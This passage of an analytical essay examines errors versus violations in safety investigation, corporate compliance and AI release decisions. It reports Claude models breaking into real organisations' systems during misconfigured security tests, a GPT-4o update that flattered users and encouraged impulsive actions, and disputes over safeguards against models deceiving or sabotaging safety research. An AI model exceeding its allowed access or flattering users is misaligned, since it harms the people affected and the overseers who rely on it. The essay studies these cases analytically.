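It may be partly reasonable to judge care more harshly after a permanent injury, because a case summary leaves things out and the injury might suggest that the care was worse than described. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, reduced the need for such guesses by also giving their 212 participants the findings of an investigation. Participants still held staff more responsible when the patient died than when there was little or no harm, though the difference was modest (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale).

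Lea and colleagues found that patient safety experts were less biased overall, but still showed some bias. Of the 41 experts, six recommended punitive action when there was little or no harm, and ten did when the patient died. Among other healthcare staff, the share doubled from 12.7% to 25.4%.

None of these participants had to classify an act as an error or a violation. But investigators often have to infer intention from ambiguous evidence, and a death could affect that inference in the same way.

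### Do trained raters agree?

The best data on agreement come from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a scheme based on Reason's work that investigators use to code the causes of accidents. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of acts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

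In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) asked 125 safety professionals with two days' training to sort 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports into 19 categories.

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Routine violation | 0.76 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 |
| Exceptional violation | 0.63 |
| Skill-based error (slips and lapses) | 0.56 |
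| Decision error (mistakes) | 0.46 |

The values for errors are low largely because raters confused one kind of error with another. Ten statements were most often rated as routine or exceptional violations, and for each of them fewer than 10% of raters chose any kind of error. So these raters could usually tell an error from a violation.

But their task was easier because someone else had already read the accident report and written the cause in a sentence. If that person wrote that a worker ignored a rule, they had already decided that the act was intentional.

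Raters agree less when they are given a full account. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, gave 123 American naval aviators an account of one of two real accidents and a military version of HFACS with 147 detailed codes. The aviators were training as safety officers and had practised with the codes for two hours. Agreement on the three violation codes averaged 0.38 for one accident and 0.33 for the other, on an index where 0 means random answers and 1 means total agreement. Both averages were well below the 0.6 that O'Connor counted as substantial agreement.

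Two experts judged that the first accident involved a routine violation, but only 13.8% of the aviators chose that code. Based on the agreement figures, at least two-fifths of them chose no violation code. In the second accident, 81% agreed with the experts that there was a violation through lack of discipline, so flagrant cases seem easier to recognise.

More training may help coders agree on how to classify an act. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement, with better results after more training. Wiegmann and Shappell developed the classification system, so they are not neutral judges. Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed their conclusion and reported that the Air Force stopped coding some classes of ground accident in October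 2015 because the military version of the system was unreliable.

### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a researcher in human factors, argues in *Just culture* (2008) that people create culpability after an act by choosing one way of describing what happened, rather than discovering it as a property of the act. On this view, better training wouldn't solve the problem, and calling an act culpable can't explain why it occurred.

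Dekker argues that answering each of Reason's questions requires another judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as intent and how to prove it. Skilled workers constantly adapt written procedures to real conditions, and anyone who calls this a violation has already assumed that the rule was right and the worker wrong. A "deficiency" in training may be normal for the industry. Dekker thinks the important question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts, and that no list of questions can answer it.

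Dekker's main example is a surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The hospital had weak quality control, and the surgeon testified that he had to operate with medical students instead of regular junior staff. Dekker thinks an investigator could equally describe the deaths as a problem of training, management or the hospital's resources, and each description leads to a different remedy. The threat of prosecution also deters people from reporting errors more than from making them. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss.

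The objection is strong against blame but weaker against the distinction between errors and violations. Whether the phlebotomist deserved punishment is a matter of judgement, but whether she knew the rule when she left the bedside is a fact about her state of mind, even if an investigator can't establish it with certainty.

Much of the research also avoids hindsight. Cockpit observers record departures from procedure on ordinary flights, before anyone knows how the flight will end, and crews who skip procedures also make more errors. Drivers who report more violations on a questionnaire drive faster when researchers measure their speed. If "violation" were only a label that people applied after an accident, it would be hard to explain why violations predict crews' errors and drivers' speed. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, by Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues, three analysts used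 HFACS to classify 1,137 disruptions that observers had recorded during 65 cases at a trauma centre. Their kappa was 0.68, so analysts can agree reasonably well on events that nobody selected because of a bad outcome.

Observing people before any accident happens still requires some judgement. Cockpit observers have to guess at intention, and Dekker's question about who decides whether a rule is workable applies to their data as much as to an accident report.

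Investigators could reduce the problem by recording what a person knew before anyone decides whether to blame them. The phlebotomist knew she was breaking the rule but did not know how easily a stray tube could end up among her own. That record would give her manager a reason to explain the danger to her and her colleagues, and perhaps to buy a bedside label printer, whether or not the hospital called her act a violation.

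## Whether the distinction holds for companies

An investigator can at least ask a phlebotomist what she knew when she broke a rule, but a company that breaks a rule may employ thousands of people who knew and wanted different things. Companies decide whether to release AI models, so the distinction between errors and violations is useful for those decisions only if it works for organisations.

In *The Executive Mindset*, Mintz (1984) imagines a corporate executive driving to the office through a school zone with a 20 mph limit. In one version he drives at 50, unintentionally kills a child, and is prosecuted by the state for manslaughter. In the other he keeps to 20, arrives safely and starts making the day's decisions. The second man would score as a careful driver on the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, but that score is a poor guide to what he will approve at work, where he relies on figures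 from other people and his pay may depend on the result.

### Who knows and who decides

A driver who speeds on purpose knows the limit and chooses the speed, but in a company, one person may know the rule while another chooses the action.

Suppose a chemical company has two plants, and the law limits the dust in their exhaust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the first plant, a technician measures 210 but writes down 140, because a reading over the limit would stop production and cost his team its bonus. At the second plant, a technician measures 160 and reports it. The operations director can afford one new filter, and she sends it to the second plant.

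The technician committed a violation, while the director made a mistake, because her plan was wrong for its goal of cleaning up the dirtier plant. Teaching her to interpret emissions data wouldn't have helped, and neither would a faster reporting system, because the number she was given was false. She needed better information, the usual remedy for an error, but the way to get it was to change the technician's reasons for lying, as one would usually do to remedy a violation.

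It is hard to say whether this company knowingly exceeded the limit. The director chose where the filter went without knowing about the 210. The technician knew but had no say over the filter. Their intentions differ too. The director may sincerely want both plants under the limit and also have designed the bonus that gave the technician a reason to lie. The site manager between them may suspect that 140 is too good to be true and decide not to ask. A just culture, which judges individuals one at a time, could clear the director and discipline the technician without anyone changing the bonus.

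Errors by management can also cause violations by staff. If head office underestimates how long a job takes, engineers given one hour for two hours' work have to skip steps or miss the deadline.

Researchers who study corporate crime mostly avoid asking who knew what. The usual definition, from the criminologist John Braithwaite, covers any conduct by a company, or by employees acting for it, that the law forbids and can punish. It includes price-fixing, which is hard to do by accident, but also failing to send a report to a regulator, which someone may have forgotten. Figures for corporate crime therefore mix violations with errors.

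### Companies that calculate, disagree or can't cope

In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of corporate rule-breaker and matched each with a role for the regulator. The last column of the table adds the nearest category of unsafe act.

| Kind of company | Why it breaks the rule | Regulator's role | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking the rule pays | Police officer, who inspects and punishes | Violation |
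| Political citizen | Its managers think the rule is unreasonable | Politician, who persuades and sometimes gives way | Violation |
| Organisationally incompetent | Its managers don't know the rule or fail to organise the work so that staff follow it | Consultant, who informs and advises | Error |

The calculating company breaks a rule when:

saving from breaking it > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

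If a filter costs $100,000 a year and a company sees a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine for not having one, the expected fine is $50,000 and the company doesn't buy the filter. If inspectors raise the chance to 30%, the expected fine is $150,000 and the filter becomes the cheaper option. A company that objects to the rule may refuse the filter in both cases, and a heavier fine could make it more resistant. An incompetent company may not know that it needs a filter.

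The three rows don't always correspond neatly to errors and violations. If staff falsify records and their managers fail to notice, the staff have committed violations and the managers have made an error. A company can also choose to be incompetent, because that may be cheaper than paying for training and supervision. And one company can belong in all three rows. For example, it might break pollution rules for profit, disobey a labour law it objects to and lose track of its paperwork.

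Researchers can test whether a company was unwilling or unable to follow a rule by changing its incentives but not its staff, knowledge or equipment. If it then complies, it was able to comply before. They can also teach it something without changing the penalties, and if it then complies, it was probably willing all along. If a study changes both incentives and knowledge at once, researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

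### Laws and penalties

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of whether laws, punishment and regulation reduce corporate crime. The table gives their average results for studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Some compared two groups of companies, and the reviewers expressed the difference in standard deviations. Others calculated a correlation. A positive number means less crime.

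| Type of legal pressure | Difference between groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 0.02 (5 results) | Too few studies |
| Punishment | 0.20 (5 results) | 0.08 (10 results) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.87 (8 results), significant | -0.06 (18 results) |
| Several types together | Too few studies | 0.11 (6 results), significant |

These results are weak and inconsistent. Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages, including some for individuals and for whole regions. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. The two figures for regulatory policy contradict each other, and the reviewers' conclusion that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies contradicts their own result of 0.87. In a later journal version, *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues used 80 results from 58 studies and concluded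 that regulatory policy was the only single strategy that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that too much regulation might make some companies defiant, which would explain why more regulation is sometimes associated with more crime. A simpler explanation is that inspectors spend most of their time on the worst offenders. More inspections would then be associated with more crime even if inspections reduced it, just as convicted drivers may drink and drive as often as others even if being convicted made them do it less.

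Combining several types of legal pressure was the only approach that consistently affected both individuals and companies. Kagan and Scholz's scheme would predict this, since a mixed group of rule-breakers should need a mixture of remedies. But a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between companies, and no study in this group followed companies over time. Across the whole review, studies with weaker methods tended to find stronger deterrence, so the true effect may be even smaller.

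The review can't separate companies' unwillingness to comply from their inability to do so. As Simpson and colleagues point out, companies learn what is forbidden from the same laws that threaten them with punishment, and they learn where they are failing from inspections and warning letters. Simpson and colleagues tested whether ten features of the studies, such as the country and the type of offence, explained the differences in results, but they did not test whether it mattered if the offence was deliberate.

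The same four researchers later used this data to criticise their own method in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), arguing that pooling studies causes problems when they measure something as loosely defined as corporate crime. Schell‐Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, set out plans for an updated review with a narrower focus.

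### Safety inspections

Random inspections avoid the problem of inspectors choosing the worst offenders. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 workplaces in dangerous Californian industries that the safety regulator had selected at random for inspection. They compared each with a similar workplace that had not had an inspection, using records from 1996 to 2006, and calculated:

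effect = change at inspected workplaces − change at uninspected workplaces

Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or a company's chances of survival.

The regulator chose which companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it chose, so they had to find similar companies themselves for comparison. Some of these may have been on the list but escaped inspection because the inspectors used their discretion. The US Department of Labor therefore classes the study as nonexperimental, although its title implies a randomised trial, and rates its evidence as moderate. It also notes that injuries followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

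The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. In the year of the lottery and the three years after it, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the others did. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of a visit was a reduction of about 4%. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

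Inspectors also visited 24% of the other workplaces within three years, which would hide part of the effect. A crude correction divides the 3% by the gap between the two inspection rates:

3% / (0.80 − 0.24) = 5.4%

The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The longer period and a better adjustment for the extra visits may each explain some of the difference. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the analysis.

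When an inspector finds a saw without a guard, an owner who removed the guard to speed up production may replace it to avoid a fine, while an owner who didn't know the saw needed one may install it because the inspector explained the danger. Injuries fall in both cases, so these studies don't show why inspections work.

A regulator may be able to reduce injuries without knowing why a company breaks the rules. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether an owner breaks the rules out of calculation or incompetence.

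### Penalties compared with advice

If companies mostly break safety rules because they don't know better, advisory visits should help about as much as fines. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) assessed 43 studies and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. According to AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, the review found equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not. The trade magazine Canadian HR Reporter adds that advisory visits had no effect on injuries either.

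These results are uncertain evidence for unwillingness over incapacity, because the contrast may come from the kinds of company in each group and not from the penalty. Inspectors impose penalties where they find something wrong, so many inspections without a penalty must have taken place at workplaces that were already following the rules and had little to improve. Companies that receive advisory visits may also be the ones that already take safety seriously.

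Another review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), was much more cautious about similar evidence. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the evidence is of low or very low quality. It called for randomised trials.

Researchers in Norway have since run a trial with a suitable design. They randomly assigned 132 municipalities with home-care services to groups that included labour inspections, guidance workshops and no intervention (*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, 2024). However, they measured sick leave and employees' health, which depend on much more than whether an employer follows the rules. Inspections can also teach employers the rules, so a similar trial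 would separate the two explanations better if it also compared inspections with and without the threat of a fine.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating unwillingness, because the same firms faced two sets of incentives at once. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

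Each audit team had to have four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years, so a lack of qualifications was not the obvious problem. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

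Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
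- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows what the engineers and auditors each found there for particulates, the dust and soot in a factory's exhaust.

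| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just under it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Poor measurement can't easily explain this pattern, because it would make some readings too high and others too low, while these auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the engineers did, probably because making up an ordinary passing reading was cheaper than measuring and documenting an excellent one.

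An official who trusted these reports would often have been wrong. Out of every 100 factories, 59 were over the limit and the auditors reported at most seven of them. The other 52 or more must have been among the 93 with clean reports, so the share of clean reports that were false was at least:

(59 − 7) / 93 = 56%

The regulator faced the same problem as the chemical company's director, but on a larger scale. The figure is approximate because the engineers came some days after the auditors and pollution varies from day to day. The regulator had stopped trusting the audits and barely used them, which avoided some errors but also meant that an honest report did little good.

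Auditors under the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, across all the pollutants in the study. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the reformed one. Those factories were, if anything, slightly cleaner than the others, so worse pollution can't explain the difference. Lack of skill can't explain it either, because the same firms that produced honest reports under the new system often chose not to under the old one.

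A further comparison of each firm's readings with the engineers' gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This comparison used far fewer readings than the main analysis.

Some of the false reports look like situational violations rather than products of greed, because an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 can't do it properly without losing money. The reform also raised the fee, but the trial tested all four parts of the reform together, so it can't show how much the higher fee contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every reformed factory's auditor became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no randomised comparison for the bonus.

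The reform also affected the factories. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, although capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

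The calculating company that Kagan and Scholz describe would behave much like this. When the regulator's own inspectors found a factory just over the limit, the factory received a closure warning or lost its electricity or water less than 10% of the time. For factories at more than ten times the limit, this happened over 70% of the time. Accurate reports therefore raised the expected penalty most for the dirtiest factories, which were the ones that cleaned up.

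The evidence on the factories is less clear-cut than the evidence on the auditors, because the reform changed both what owners knew and their risk of being penalized. Each factory received a copy of its audit, with recommendations for controlling pollution, so an honest report may have told some owners for the first time how bad their pollution was. Owners of the dirtiest factories also had the most to learn. Penalties are still the likelier explanation, since owners could have paid for an accurate audit before the reform.

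Duflo and colleagues did not test training for auditors, so their trial covers only one of the two remedies. Training would probably have done little for audit firms that already reported more honestly at other factories. It might have helped with ordinary measurement errors, which the trial was not designed to study. The results also cover only two years in one state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who check the auditors might eventually collude with them.

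## Errors and violations in past AI release decisions

A release decision is a company's decision to make a model available to users, or to use it widely inside the company. Nobody has run a trial like the one in Gujarat on AI companies, so the evidence about these decisions consists of individual cases. Most became public because the company published an account, a watchdog complained or an employee spoke to a journalist.

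These cases are not a random sample of release decisions, so they can't show how often AI companies make errors or commit violations, or which is more common. Companies also have more reason to publicise their errors than their violations, so most accounts of errors come from the companies themselves, while most allegations of violations come from outsiders.

### The steps of a release decision

In a typical release decision, staff test the model, interpret the results, and compare them with a written rule about which safeguards the model needs. Someone with authority then approves the release, and engineers carry it out. People can make errors or commit violations at every step.

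| Step | Possible error | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A badly configured test gives a meaningless result | Staff skip a test that the rules require |
| Interpretation | Analysts trust the wrong measure | An analyst reports a result as better than they know it to be |
| Written rule | Managers misunderstand which safeguards the rule requires | Managers adopt a reading that they know is wrong |
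| Approval | The approver relies on a false summary | A team goes ahead without the approval it needs |
| Release | An engineer forgets to switch on a safeguard | A team releases the model to more people than the approver allowed |

An error in testing can lead to a bad decision even if everyone does the later steps properly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

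Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August 2026 while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already released that model before anyone noticed the case. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. The misconfiguration and the incomplete search both look like errors, since it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted either.

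Some errors affect safeguards rather than tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then changed its past rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

AI companies sometimes delay releases over safety concerns, as OpenAI did with one model, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Delays probably attract less attention than failures, so the best-known cases may make companies' decisions look worse than they usually are.

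### Law, safety frameworks and internal procedures

An AI company can break three kinds of rule: the law, its safety framework, and its internal procedures. The safety framework is a published document that lists the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. An internal procedure might require a committee's approval. Outsiders may never learn that a company has broken an internal procedure, because they may not know the procedure exists.

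California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, a news summary, gives the law's threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars.

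The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which is close to the distinction between an error and a violation. But the exemption covers only statements. A company that honestly misunderstood its own framework could therefore still break the law by departing from it, even though safety researchers would call that a mistake rather than a violation.

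Under SB 53, each company largely writes the rule it must obey. A release that is legal for a company with a vague framework could be illegal for one that had promised more, and a company can loosen its framework before a release. Counting violations of SB 53 would therefore be a poor way to compare companies' safety, just as counting violations is a poor way to compare hospitals that have different numbers of rules.

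### Permitted risk-taking

Permitted risk-taking means knowingly accepting a danger that no applicable rule forbids. It is neither an error nor a violation. Suppose that a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a test of hacking ability, and consider three managers who each release a model without them:

- The first manager's model scored 68, but a fault in a spreadsheet shows 58. She has made an error.
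- The second manager sees a score of 68 and goes ahead anyway. He has committed a violation.
- The third manager sees a correct score of 58. She knows that the test is imprecise and that the model's real ability may be above 60, but the rule mentions only the score.

If the test's measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its real ability is above 60 is:

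P(Z > (60 − 58) / 3) = P(Z > 0.67) ≈ 25%

where Z is a standard normal variable. The third manager has accepted a one in four chance that her model is as dangerous as those the rule was meant to catch. Reason's questions for classifying unsafe acts would handle her as badly as the manager who avoided testing his bolts. If a similar colleague would have done the same, she has made a "blameless error", although she understood the risk perfectly well.

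Decisions that no rule covers matter more for AI companies than for airlines, which have a written procedure for almost everything. For example, a company that shortens its testing to meet a launch date doesn't violate a rule if no rule sets a minimum amount of testing.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report may have been a violation. Security researchers raised concerns about the model less than a month after the company published a revised framework, which no longer covered the use of models for persuasion. According to CyberScoop, the company's policy required a report for deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report did not address. If GPT-4.1 had no such chance, the policy did not require a report. Whether OpenAI was taking a risk depends on what its staff thought the model might do, and the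 policy is not evidence of that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

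Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

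According to OpenAI, the decision was a mistake in interpreting the evidence. The user trial was a poor test for flattery because it measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like being flattered. The new training signal had the same weakness. The trial's positive results were therefore much weaker evidence against the testers' doubts than they seemed.

OpenAI's decision to launch doesn't seem to have been a violation. Its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but its process did not treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

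Permitted risk-taking is harder to rule out, because OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts when it decided to launch. If the managers believed the trial had resolved those doubts, they made a mistake. If they thought the testers might well be right and launched anyway, they took a risk that no rule forbade. OpenAI's account fits a mistake better, but a company would also find a mistake easier to admit than a deliberate risk.

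OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement and the user trials look good. If its managers overrode the testers' doubts again for the same reasons, that might now be a violation.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without telling users. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises this account from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which was based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

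If the report is accurate, this is the clearest violation among these cases, because Microsoft broke an internal procedure at the approval step and, given OpenAI's advice, someone at Microsoft probably knew there was a problem. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o, though, because it comes from journalists' sources rather than a detailed account by the company responsible.

It also isn't clear who at Microsoft knew what. A manager who received OpenAI's advice and ordered the test anyway would have committed a violation. An engineer who thought the test was an ordinary search experiment that the board didn't need to see would have made a mistake about the rule. The messages between the two companies and the names of their recipients would help settle which description fits.

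### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the accompanying safety report, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its framework. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) reported a more definite statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who posted that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

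OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and restrictions on who could use the most advanced capabilities. The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required these safeguards for a High model, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and that the company had therefore violated SB 53.

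OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time.

There are at least three ways to classify the release. If OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, and the model lacked that autonomy, the company broke no rule. If the Midas Project's reading is right but OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading, the company made a mistake about what it had promised. If OpenAI knew its reading was wrong, it committed a violation. A regulator or court could rule on what the framework required without establishing what OpenAI's managers believed.

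OpenAI's explanation would be much more credible if its staff had read "in conjunction with" that way since they wrote the framework, but it would look more like an excuse if the reading first appeared when a model was about to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it had less reason to misunderstand it than an aircraft engineer has to misunderstand a manufacturer's manual. But it published its reading with the model, which a company wouldn't normally do if it hoped nobody would notice.

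A similar argument followed in July over a more capable model that OpenAI was using internally. Fortune (2026) quotes two critics who thought the model met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires certain safeguards before development can continue. One of them, from the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had operated independently for days. Both were interpreting the framework themselves, so this too is an alleged violation rather than an established one.

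### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

A company can also make an error, or mislead people, when it describes the risk of models it already uses. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. It saw material that the public did not, so its reviews are better evidence than most outside criticism.

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was probably a slip, because it would be odd to leave a deliberate distortion where a reviewer could find it.

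The August report covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but this was a best guess that rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

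That doubt matters because a reassuring result is worth little if the same methods would also have given it for a dangerous model. The effect of a result on the odds that the risk is low is:

new odds = old odds × P(reassuring result if risk is low) / P(reassuring result if risk is high)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring result, someone who began with even odds would multiply them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and be only 54% confident that the risk was low.

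Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also disclosed some of its doubts in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), including the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Continuing to use the models while acknowledging that possibility looks more like permitted risk-taking than an error.

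METR's November work dealt with whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

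In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

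METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. This doesn't prove that the August statement was false. Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR was comparing two periods, and it attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to:

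1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the earlier rate

The true effect of AI could be larger, because Anthropic already had some help from AI in the earlier period. The better criticism of the public statement is that it left out the company's uncertainty about a figure so close to two.

### How to tell whether the understatement was an error

The people who wrote the private version acknowledged that the factor might exceed two. Whoever prepared the public version might have dropped this caveat by accident while shortening the text, or removed it to protect confidential information or to appear safely below two. The drafts and the comments on them would be the most direct evidence of what happened. Confidentiality seems the weakest explanation, since a sentence about uncertainty would hardly help a competitor.

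Researchers could also compare many public statements with their private versions. As with the auditors' readings in Gujarat, errors that all point the same way would suggest a motive. If a company's honest errors were equally likely to make its models look safer or more dangerous, the chance that all of n errors would make them look safer is:

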